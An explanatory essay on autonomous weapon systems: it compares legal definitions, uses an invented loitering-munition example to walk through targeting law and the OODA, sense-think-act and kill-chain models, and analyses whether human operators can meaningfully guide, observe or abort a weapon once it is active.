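# The operator's role after an autonomous weapon is activated: decision loops, human control and legal accountability

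## What activation changes: the weapon, the operator and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further action by an operator. An early example, the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. Most autonomous weapons since then have had similarly narrow uses, against missiles, radars or warships in places with few or no civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are now expanding the range of targets and the places where these weapons can be used. Since 2014 governments have discussed the consequences in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

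Activation is the human act after which the weapon can apply force in response to what its sensors detect, without further human action. Hesitation that would have delayed the attack before activation now lets it go ahead. Depending on the weapon, an operator may still be able to intervene.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense wrote the first national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* compares the two versions. The current version covers a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes those designed to let an operator override them.

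The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes autonomous weapons in nearly the same terms and also explains what triggers a strike. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a human activates the weapon, which then strikes when readings from the environment (heat, shape, speed, radar emissions) fit a "target profile", a stored, general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of military vehicle.

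The third definition comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the 1980 convention. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) quotes the group's text of 5 June 2026, which describes weapons and components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator stepping in.

In all three definitions, the machine selects the particular target and applies the force. None requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC says explicitly that a technically crude device can qualify. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it, as the US definition makes explicit. The ICRC observes that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

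The three definitions differ in their details. The UN text covers only "lethal" systems and, unlike the other two, names identification as a separate function. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while many delegations in the UN group exclude them. The 2012 American directive referred to a "human operator", but the 2023 version says only "operator". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* suggests this change could allow machines to operate other machines, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a "person" and American law sometimes treats a company as a person. Sari takes "person" to mean a human being, which seems the more natural reading because the entry refers to a person who operates a weapon, and a company can do that only through its staff.

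No treaty yet makes any of these definitions binding. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a successor to the June text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. States left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

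### An invented example

In this invented case, a commander learns that truck-mounted enemy rocket launchers are firing from somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km square of countryside. The commander authorises a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator launches it, set to search the square for two hours. Its target profile is the shape and heat signature of the launcher. When its sensors register a match, the munition attacks without further approval. The operator can watch the munition's camera feed over a video link and call off an attack with an abort command.

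The munition is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, even though it has a video link and an abort command. Its operator is commonly described as "on the loop", meaning able to stop an attack but not needed to start one.

The developer built the sensors and the matching software, possibly years earlier and with no knowledge of this particular square. The commander decides to use the weapon and sets the area, the duration and the type of target. The operator runs the weapon during the mission. In a small unit one soldier may be both commander and operator, and the profile may have come from the developer or from the unit's own specialists. The roles are still worth distinguishing because each involves different knowledge at a different time. The developer knows how often the software confuses a launcher with a lorry, the commander knows the intelligence about the square, and only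 the operator might see the object before the munition hits it.

The ICRC argues that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance exactly what it will strike, when or where, because it strikes when it detects something that fits its target profile. A soldier who aims a missile at a particular bridge chooses the object, place and moment, whereas the commander in the example has chosen only a target description and a set of limits. The munition may find a launcher after ten minutes in an open field or after 110 minutes beside a farmhouse. It may also find a lorry loaded with steel pipes that matches the profile's heat and shape closely enough to be taken for a launcher.

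The commander knows roughly, but not exactly, what the weapon will strike. If it works as intended, the strike will fall inside the square, within two hours, on something that resembles a launcher. How much remains unknown depends on the size of the area, the length of the search and the number of other objects that look like the target. The ICRC wants legal limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographic scope and scale of operation, because each limit reduces the number of outcomes the user has to foresee.

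The user of a semi-autonomous weapon does not face this uncertainty about the target. The US directive defines such a weapon as one that, after activation, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If a reconnaissance drone spots a launcher, for example, the operator marks it and the munition flies there and hits it. The munition's sensors may refine the point of impact, but a human has already chosen the target. Bombs that steer to fixed coordinates work the same way, as does a radar-homing missile that a pilot fires at one known radar.

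Sari notes that a homing missile moves into the autonomous category when its users widen the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area. The UN group's June text excludes a system from its definition when the personnel who plan, order or conduct the attack have themselves settled on "the specific target or group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair explained that a specific group means one the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. A category within which the system selects what to engage does not count. The definition would therefore cover an order to strike any launcher in the square, but not an order to strike the four launchers that a drone has filmed in one orchard.

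### The dispute over "identify, select and engage"

Most of the argument in the expert group has been about which functions a weapon must perform alone to count as autonomous. In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting a target to include searching for, identifying and tracking it. The group's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, listed identification, selection and engagement separately and joined them with "or". By May 2025 the draft listed only "select and engage", because the chair reasoned that selection already includes identification. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from a group that follows the talks, describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. Many delegations defended the shorter wording as having the fewest loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting,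 and that merging them could cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored "identify".

Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in the group's debates. In the running example, it could mean detecting a warm object against cold ground with the camera, matching the object to the stored profile with software, or confirming that the object is the specific launcher somebody had already chosen. It could also mean the earlier human work of writing the profile. In its legal sense, it means establishing that the law allows the attacker to destroy the object. A machine can plainly do the first, but whether it can do the last is among the most contested questions in the field.

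The connecting word matters as much as the verbs. If a weapon meets the definition only when it identifies *and* selects *and* engages without human intervention, a human who takes over any one of these steps removes it from the definition. A variant of the munition might find the launcher, show it on the operator's screen and wait for a click before diving. The operator might study the picture for a minute, or click within half a second because the last thirty suggestions were sound. Both count as human intervention, because the wording doesn't specify how carefully the operator must check. If the definition used "or" instead of "and", the variant would still meet it, because it identified the launcher without human intervention. But many homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully might meet it too, and some delegations objected to the 2026 drafts for that reason.

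The chair's explanations in September partly close the gap. He recorded that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a munition with a setting that skips the click is an autonomous weapon even when its users leave the setting off, while one that always needs the click probably is not, even if the click has become a formality. Sari argues that neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automatic, because people write the profile and choose the category of target even for a fully autonomous weapon. In his view, the useful question for a definition is which parts of the work fall to the operator and which to the system.

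### Three weapons in service

Before activating the Phalanx gun system, its crew sets the parameters for what counts as a threat. Phalanx then searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, and checks whether they have been destroyed. Most of this sequence takes seconds, and the operator provides no input during it. The ICRC says the user can cancel or suspend an attack by this type of gun, and it counts such guns as autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom suggested in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets using a controller's parameters but does not select them by its own reasoning, which would exclude it from that category.

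Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, is the closest real weapon to the invented example. Its operators set the search area before launch, and it carries a library of known hostile radar signatures. After launch it searches for emissions and attacks any that match the library, without further human confirmation. The invented munition looks for launchers, which are harder to distinguish from civilian objects. Few civilian objects emit signals like a radar's, but a launcher that has stopped firing can be recognized only by its heat and shape, which a civilian truck may share.

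With a land mine, the human contribution ends almost as soon as the weapon becomes active. A soldier chooses the place, lays the mine and arms it, and then nobody supervises it until a person or vehicle sets it off by coming near. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because a sensor reading triggers the force and no human chooses the victim. Sari answers that a mine selects nothing, since it typically applies no discriminating criteria and makes no choice between possible targets. Many delegations also see no need to include mines, since a separate protocol to the convention already regulates them. Whether mines belong in the definition depends on whether it is meant to cover any force that no human directs at a particular victim, or only machines that choose targets.

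### The rules of targeting

No general treaty on autonomous weapons exists, but the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Most of the discussion concerns three of its rules, whose main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the basic duty of precaution is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

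*Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and weapons, meet the first condition by their nature. Others meet it only through their use, as when an army uses a civilian truck to carry troops, and they stop being military objectives when that use ends. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons much riskier against this second kind of object. A weapon with a target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The running example is easier because a rocket launcher is a military objective by nature. It would be harder if the commander knew that similar-looking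 civilian vehicles crossed the square. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon when one can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Attackers must not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The assessment is based on what the attacker could reasonably foresee beforehand, and it depends heavily on where and when the attack happens. A strike on a launcher that raises little difficulty in an empty field may be unlawful beside a crowded clinic. The commander in the example does not know, when launching the munition, which of these strikes it will carry out.

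*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. Those who conduct military operations must take constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. These duties fall on people, and the ICRC insists that the humans who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness and remain accountable for that judgement, whatever technical tasks they hand to a machine.

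The ICRC holds that this judgement must be made at activation and must cover every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. In the example, that means 100 square kilometres and two hours, including any changes the commander can reasonably foresee, such as villagers returning from market along a road through the square. Sari disagrees about the timing. He holds that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found one.

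## How OODA, sense-think-act and the kill chain describe human control

The ICRC and Sari disagree about when, between the commander's order and the strike, a person must judge the target. People in this debate describe the events in that period with three cycles. The OODA loop comes from a theory of combat, the sense-think-act cycle from robotics, and the kill chain from military planning. Writers on autonomous weapons often treat the three as interchangeable, which causes much of the confusion about whether a human is "in the loop".

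### Boyd's loop

John Boyd (1927–1997) was an American fighter pilot who taught air combat, helped design the F-15 and F-16, and spent his retirement working out how people win conflicts. He presented the results in long briefings and published almost nothing. Air University Press printed the slides in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, edited by his biographer Grant Hammond.

Boyd's theory began with dogfights, for which he wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while turning more tightly. Its pilot could then choose when to fight and make an attacker overshoot. Boyd extended the idea to conflict in general, arguing that a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. The adversary then responds to a situation that has already changed,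 and confusion spreads as its picture of events becomes less accurate. Boyd's examples included American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea and the German attack on France in 1940.

Observing means taking in information about the surroundings, the opponent and the effects of one's last move. Orienting means making sense of that information. Boyd thought people do this with images of the world that come from their genetic heritage, culture, previous experience and present circumstances. Deciding means choosing a course of action, and acting means carrying it out. Boyd's last diagram labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". The result gives the person something new to observe.

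Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how a person observes, decides and acts. Suppose two officers look at the same long, warm vehicle on a screen. One, who has hunted rocket launchers in this district for a year, notices that it is parked outside a builder's yard, but the other doesn't notice the yard. They disagree about what the vehicle is before either has decided anything. Boyd's final sketch, from 1995, also has arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" that run straight from orientation to action and skip the decision. A practised pilot, for example, reacts without deliberating because training has prepared the response.

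Boyd did not intend the OODA loop as a design for machines. He complained that military planners who wanted more satellites and fusion centres were trying to solve problems of command with hardware. He preferred to rely on people who had shared enough experience to act together with few explicit orders. Hammond calls the loop organic rather than mechanistic. He objects to the popular diagram of four words joined by circular arrows, which he says Boyd never drew.

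Hammond's objection is only partly fair. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, reports that Boyd was still describing a linear sequence of four steps as late as 1989. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from the same blog, adds that a briefing at the aircraft maker Lockheed that year showed the loop as four words in a cycle and likened it to a quality-control routine. The simple version therefore goes back to Boyd and his circle. Every version, though, has two sides, each trying to disrupt the other's understanding. A diagram of one weapon working through four steps has no opponent, so it leaves out what Boyd was trying to explain.

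### Sense-think-act and the kill chain

Roboticists describe a machine as something that senses, thinks and acts. Sensors turn the surroundings into data, a computer works out a response, and motors or other devices carry it out. The cycle then repeats, often many times a second, with the sensors picking up the result of the last action. To an engineer, this describes a machine's parts and how they connect, and it doesn't require an opponent or a person. A robot vacuum cleaner completes the cycle when it detects a wall and turns away, and a munition completes it when it detects that it has drifted off course and moves its fins.

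Hammond reports that Boyd's first version of the loop began with "sensing", which he changed because people laughed at "SODA loop". OODA and sense-think-act are so similar that it is easy to map one onto the other. *Understanding “the Loop”* (Marra and McNeil, 2013), an influential law review article on drones, used OODA to explain how machines function. It distinguishes autonomy from automation partly by how often a machine interacts with its operator and how much uncertainty it tolerates in its environment. The invented munition is highly autonomous by the first measure, since it can search for two hours unaided, but it might score low on the second if its software works well over open fields and badly in a village.

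A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack. The usual American version has six:

- *Find*: detect a possible target.
- *Fix*: establish where it is.
- *Track*: keep it under observation.
- *Target*: decide whether to attack it and with what.
- *Engage*: apply force.
- *Assess*: check the result.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work describes how American forces have automated more and more of this sequence since 1943, when they first used a torpedo that homed on the sound of submarines.

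The kill chain is the most useful of the three cycles for identifying when a person activates a weapon. According to Work, a person activates a semi-autonomous weapon after the "target" step. A person activates an autonomous weapon before the "find" step, at least for the particular object it will hit.

The table compares the three cycles as they apply to the munition searching for launchers. The matches are approximate because each cycle describes something different.

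| Kill chain | OODA | Sense-think-act | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Observe | Sense | Commander receives reports of rocket fire from the square | Munition scans the square and detects a warm object |
| Fix | Observe | Sense | Nobody knows where any launcher is | Munition works out the object's position |
| Track | Observe | Sense | Nobody | Munition follows the object; operator may watch |
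| Target | Orient and decide | Think | Specialists write the profile; commander sets target type, area and duration | Munition matches the object to the profile and selects it; operator may abort |
| Engage | Act | Act | Operator launches the munition, but no force is applied yet | Munition dives; operator may still have time to abort |
| Assess | Observe again | Sense again | Nothing to assess | Operator or another unit examines the result, since the munition no longer exists |

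After activation, the attack requires no human contribution until somebody assesses the damage. The last column lists only things the operator may do. The "fix" and "track" rows show no human work before launch. If people could fix and track the target by then, the commander could send an ordinary guided missile.

### What "think" leaves out

The table matches both "orient" and "decide" to "think". Combining them loses little for a simple machine, because interpretation and choice are the same calculation. The munition's software calculates how closely an object's heat and shape fit the stored profile, and the munition attacks if the score passes a threshold. The people who wrote the profile and set the threshold did the interpreting earlier, for launchers in general.

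For a person, orienting and deciding are different steps. Suppose the operator sees the lorry loaded with steel pipes. To orient, the operator asks whether it is a launcher, why it would be parked there, and whether the enemy battery has already left the district. To decide, the operator asks whether to attack now, wait until the lorry moves away from the farmhouse, or leave it alone. An operator can fail at either step. One who mistakes pipes for rocket tubes needs better pictures or more knowledge of the area, while one who correctly identifies a launcher and then attacks it beside a clinic needs better rules or better judgement. An investigator using a diagram with a single "think" box would record both as the same failure.

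The merger also hides the possibility that a person still makes the decision but no longer does the orienting. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a pair of articles from the US National Defense University, describes AI systems that rank, filter and frame information before a human sees it. The human still has the authority to choose, but chooses from what the system has presented. This could easily happen with the variant of the munition that waits for a click. If the operator's screen shows a vehicle inside a red box marked "launcher", the system has already interpreted the scene, a step Boyd considered more important than the choice itself.

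Software that took account of the builder's yard, the local traffic and the battery's recent movements would be doing some of what Boyd meant by orienting. But the sense-think-act description gives readers no reason to ask where the software's interpretation came from or how much of the situation it covered.

In Boyd's OODA diagram, some arrows run from orientation straight to action, which reflects how a trained person often acts without making a separate decision. This creates a problem on the human side too, because an operator who clicks out of habit completes the "decide" step without making a decision.

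### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "in the loop" is older than Boyd's theory. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. Pedelty's loop was the engineer's feedback loop, in which a system measures its output and corrects it, as a thermostat does. Marra and McNeil later asserted that when commentators debate whether drones leave humans in, on or out of the loop, "it is the OODA Loop they are talking about", and many writers now assume the same.

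One can derive the labels from OODA by asking which of its four stages a human performs. *Hyperwar*, an article from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, does this for three American programmes. In Project Maven, software analysed drone footage and passed possible targets to people who decided what to do about them, so the humans were in the loop. The article places the crew of a Phalanx gun in its autonomous mode on the loop. It places humans out of the loop for LOCUST, a swarm of small drones, on the grounds that the machines observe, orient, decide and act without human intervention.

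Work derives nearly the same categories from the other two cycles. He describes an in-the-loop weapon as one that performs one task in the engagement sequence and then waits for the user to act. An on-the-loop weapon can "sense, decide, and act on its own" while a human supervises and can abort.

Definitions of "in the loop" differ in how much the human must do. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an article on the war in Ukraine, counts a weapon as in-the-loop if it needs human authorisation to select targets and apply force. A British training card made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, is stricter, requiring human input at every stage. A munition that searched alone for two hours and then asked permission to strike would not meet the card's definition, though it might meet the article's. The card also lists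 people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop; those "after" it only review what happened.

Removing the invented munition's video link would move its operator from on the loop to out of it, even if nothing else about the weapon changed. The United States developed a similar weapon in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers, and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of striking the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let the weapon request human input, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

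### One missile, several loops

The labels are unreliable because they can refer to more than one loop. A 2024 essay in Providence, an American magazine about Christianity and foreign policy, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot detects an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates a course to intercept it.

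The pilot is in the loop that includes the decision to attack this aircraft and release the missile, but outside the missile's own guidance loop, in which it measures the target's position, computes a course and steers. Under the US directive, the AMRAAM used in this way is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, and this classification does not depend on which loop is meant.

DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control. The driver sets the speed, steers, and can switch the system off, so the driver is in the loop of driving but only supervises the narrower loop that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. He also considers the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes direction from a pilot in a nearby fighter. A former Air Force secretary compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. DiNapoli is inclined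 to put the pilot on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, describes a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The legal scholar James Baker takes the opposite extreme and maintains that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, a standard that would put a human in the loop even for a land mine.

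These disagreements have a common cause, which is that the loops are nested. A slower loop sets the task for a faster one inside it. The invented munition has at least three:

- *Steering.* Many times a second, the munition measures its position and adjusts its fins. No human takes part.
- *Engagement.* Over seconds or minutes, it detects an object, compares it with the profile and dives. The operator is on this loop.
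- *Mission.* Over hours, the commander studies the intelligence, orders a launch, learns the result and considers whether to send another munition. The commander is in this loop.

A single flight can therefore have humans in, on and out of the loop at the same time. Marra and McNeil recognised part of this difficulty in a companion paper, quoted by DiNapoli, which notes that a machine may run through its loop hundreds or thousands of times in one mission. Saying that "a human is in the loop" is meaningful only if the speaker specifies which loop. For autonomous weapons, the useful loop to specify is the engagement of a particular target, because that is where the legal definitions place autonomy.

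### The critics, and what the labels still do

The first of DiNapoli's four objections is that the labels have unclear boundaries. He adds that they set no standard for what the human contributes, and gives the example of C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, usually within a very short window, and the gun then fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon and said it approached the limits of human reaction. Such an operator is in the loop by the usual definition, even if there is only time for a reflex.

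The labels also draw attention to the person at the controls and away from those who worked on the system earlier. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. With the munition, the equivalent mistake would be to study the operator's slow reaction to the lorry without asking who wrote a profile that a load of pipes could match.

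DiNapoli's last complaint, which the Providence essay also makes, is that loop language leads people to start from the machine's task and then look for a place to put the human. The essay proposes starting from the human's task and asking where a machine could help. This objection is weaker than the others. It is a fair criticism of how people design systems, but a commander who thinks first about the human task can still want to know whether the weapon will wait for approval.

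Loop language has also misled people about American policy, which requires a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Work confirms that it mandates neither an in-the-loop nor an on-the-loop arrangement. Yet the Providence essay describes Pentagon officials reassuring audiences, at one conference after another, that policy always requires a human in the loop. Some officials were describing narrower rules, such as a Pentagon officer responsible for defences against small drones, who told reporters in 2021 that his forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop.

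Annett and Giordano nevertheless write that the directive "mandates human involvement" in every operational engagement of AI-based systems. The directive's wording favours Work's reading. Annett and Giordano are right only if "involvement" includes activating the weapon an hour before it finds a target, and most readers would imagine a much narrower loop.

Their more original worry is that, at the last step of the kill chain, commanders may infer success instead of observing it, because they often learn the effects of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it. Suppose the munition hits the lorry and the video feed ends at impact. The unit's software logs a destroyed launcher because the lorry matched the launcher profile. The commander concludes that the profile works and sends another munition with the same settings. The mission loop no longer corrects errors, even though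 a human is in it throughout.

Annett and Giordano still use the vocabulary of the loop. In their second article, they propose mandatory in-the-loop checkpoints when an operation reaches certain escalation thresholds. DiNapoli wants to replace the loop with a standard of meaningful human control, a proposal that belongs with the case for judgement before activation.

The labels still have one use, which is to identify what happens if the human does nothing. A weapon with a human in the engagement loop strikes only with approval, while one with a human on the loop strikes unless somebody vetoes it. If the operator's screen freezes for twenty seconds just as the munition detects the lorry, the version that needs a click keeps circling, and the version with an abort command destroys the lorry. This difference doesn't depend on how careful the operator is, provided that everyone is talking about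 the same loop.

The labels differ only in the default, though, and don't measure whether an approval is thoughtful or whether a veto is possible in practice. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that a person on the loop of an active system could do what Stanislav Petrov did. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on as an attack. He had a chance to pause and question the machine, which Leins thinks merely being "on the loop" will almost certainly not provide.

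### Do faster loops force humans out?

Many military writers think the choice between approval and veto will soon stop mattering, because people are too slow for either. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, called the resulting kind of conflict "hyperwar". In a passage that the American Security Project quotes, they define it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous.

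Officials have made milder versions of the claim. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told senators that the United States had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. In the policy debate, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise describes part of military AI's operational value as completing the OODA loop faster than the adversary.

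*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that human review becomes a structural disadvantage as well as a safeguard if an adversary lets machines run all four stages without human approval. The adversary's cycle would then, according to the article, be orders of magnitude faster than that of a force that requires approval. The article limits this claim to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive.

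In those situations the argument is strong. A ship's crew cannot discuss each incoming missile when the whole engagement takes seconds. Large numbers create a similar problem. Work describes a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition picks its own target within seconds, and a force would need 40 operators to approve each target separately. Hyperwar, however, is a claim about war in general, and that claim needs several further assumptions.

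INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, calls the idea that the shorter loop wins a common over-simplification of Boyd. He did recommend a faster tempo, so the hyperwar writers have a basis for linking him to speed. But he also warned that rapidity and variety without harmony and initiative end in chaos, and he considered orientation the most important part of the loop.

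Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes two sides, A and B. B has faster loops, but A understands how B sees the situation. A controls the pace and so holds the initiative. B's speed might let it recover, but only if A fails to press its advantage. In the running example, an enemy who has worked out the target profile could place heated metal frames around the square. Munitions with very fast loops would attack the frames promptly, so the commander would run out of them sooner.

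Another assumption, that the human step sets the pace, holds for a missile approaching a ship but not for the loitering munition, which may search for 90 minutes before it finds anything. If the operator then takes ten seconds to look at the picture, the mission is hardly slower. Launcher crews fire and move off quickly, so a delay of several minutes could lose the target, and a jammed video link could make approval impossible. These are reasons to worry about long delays and communications, but they do not show that people must leave the loop because machines process data in milliseconds.

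War involves fast OODA loops nested inside slower ones, though Allen and Husain write about "the OODA loop" as if there were only one. People left the fastest loops decades ago (no pilot steers an AMRAAM missile), and few regard this as a loss of human control over war. This doesn't mean they must also leave the slower ones. The American Security Project predicts such a division, with machines taking over tactical decisions while people continue to make strategic ones.

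That division holds only while the outer loop can still correct the inner one. Suppose a commander has twenty munitions searching the square, and the first three destroy lorries. If the strikes come half an hour apart, the commander can study the pictures, realise that the profile is wrong and recall the rest. If all twenty strike within a minute, the commander still formally controls the mission but learns of the mistake too late to recall any of them.

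## What an operator can still do once the weapon is active

After launch, only the operator has a connection to the munition, so a commander who wants to recall it has to go through the operator. Legal scholar Lena Trabucco examines the operator's role in the last article of a three-part series on human control in *International Law Studies*, a US Naval War College journal. She gives operators three functions that developers and commanders do not share: guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating its engagements. Guiding and terminating are interventions because they change what the weapon does. Operators observe the weapon to learn when they need to intervene.

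### Guiding, observing and terminating

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes operators as guiding a weapon by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it within the commander's intent and the law. Suppose that twenty minutes into a munition's flight, the operator hears that villagers are walking home along a road through its search area. The operator redraws the area to leave out a strip on either side of the road. This requires a working radio link, software that accepts changes in flight, and information from another source, because the munition's camera may be pointing at a field eight kilometres away.

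Guiding fails when new information doesn't reach the operator. It can also fail when the change is too large. An operator who loads a new target profile in mid-flight may be using a combination that nobody has tested. Trabucco holds commanders responsible for overseeing updates and, where a change is substantial, for a new legal review. Operators should therefore have the authority to make fewer changes than the software allows.

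To observe the weapon's behaviour in real time, the operator needs a link from the munition and a display. The operator also has to know whether the software has matched an object to the profile, how close the match is and when the dive will begin. With video alone, the operator sees no sign of an attack until the weapon is already diving at its target. Trabucco lists the usual human problems as automation bias, fatigue during long watches, and more information than one person can absorb. Experiments and accident records are needed to show how often these cause supervisors to miss errors. Observation can also fail when the operator is fully alert.

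*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, gives the example of an uncrewed boat that has to hold its position when seaweed fouls its propeller. The automation adds engine power to compensate. The boat stays in place, so its supervisor sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit and the system fails suddenly. The essay calls such automation "brittle" and recommends graceful degradation, in which the system warns the supervisor that it is compensating, reports how fast and in which direction, and hands back some of the work before it fails.

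The munition could have a similar fault at dusk. As the ground and vehicles cool, the matches become weaker but still pass the threshold, so the operator sees the same red box. A display that showed the falling scores would give some warning, but it would not help with errors the software cannot measure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such a model may give the wrong object a high score, and the operator would have only the picture to check it against.

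Terminating means stopping an engagement that risks breaking the law or exceeding the limits of the mission. To do this, the operator needs a picture from the munition, a command link to it and enough time, and the munition needs enough height to pull out of its dive. Trabucco warns that high machine speeds and interfaces that restrict the override can make an intervention "more symbolic than substantive". Operators can stop only the attacks they recognise as mistakes, so termination also depends on how well they can observe the attack.

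When an operator aborts a dive on a lorry, the munition climbs away with its target profile unchanged and may match the same lorry again on its next circle. The operator then has to either guide it by excluding that spot from the search or deactivate it.

### How long a veto takes

Whether an abort command is any use depends on a sum. Counting from the moment the software makes its match, five steps have to finish before impact:

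*display time + comprehension time + decision time + link time + abort time < time to impact*

Display time is how long the alert takes to appear on the screen. Comprehension time is how long the operator takes to work out what the object is, and decision time is how long the operator takes to choose whether to stop the attack. Link time is the delay before the command reaches the munition, and abort time is how long the munition needs to turn away.

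In an invented example, a munition matches a lorry full of pipes to a "launcher" and will hit it 12 seconds later. The alert appears 1 second after the match. The operator needs 5 seconds to recognise the pipes and 3 more to decide to abort. The command takes 1 second to arrive and the munition takes 1 second to pull up, which makes 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 seconds, so the abort succeeds with 1 second left. If the picture is blurred and the operator needs 6.5 seconds to recognise the pipes, the total is 12.5 seconds and the abort arrives too late. Even if the whole process takes 11 seconds on average, some aborts will fail because recognition sometimes takes longer.

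If the same operator is supervising two munitions and both match a lorry at the same moment, the operator gets two alerts but can study only one picture at a time.

| Step | First alert: seconds elapsed | Second alert: seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | 1 | 1 |
| Operator understands the picture | 6 | 14 |
| Operator decides to abort | 9 | 17 |
| Command arrives | 10 | 18 |
| Munition pulls away | 11 | 19 |
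| Impact without an abort | 12 | 12 |

The operator turns to the second picture at 9 seconds and is still studying it when that munition hits at 12. Stopping it would have taken 19 seconds. Each further alert adds 8 seconds of human work, so responding to the last of *n* simultaneous alerts takes 3 + 8*n* seconds, or 27 for three. Faster radios would barely help, because the operator spends 16 of the 19 seconds understanding and deciding.

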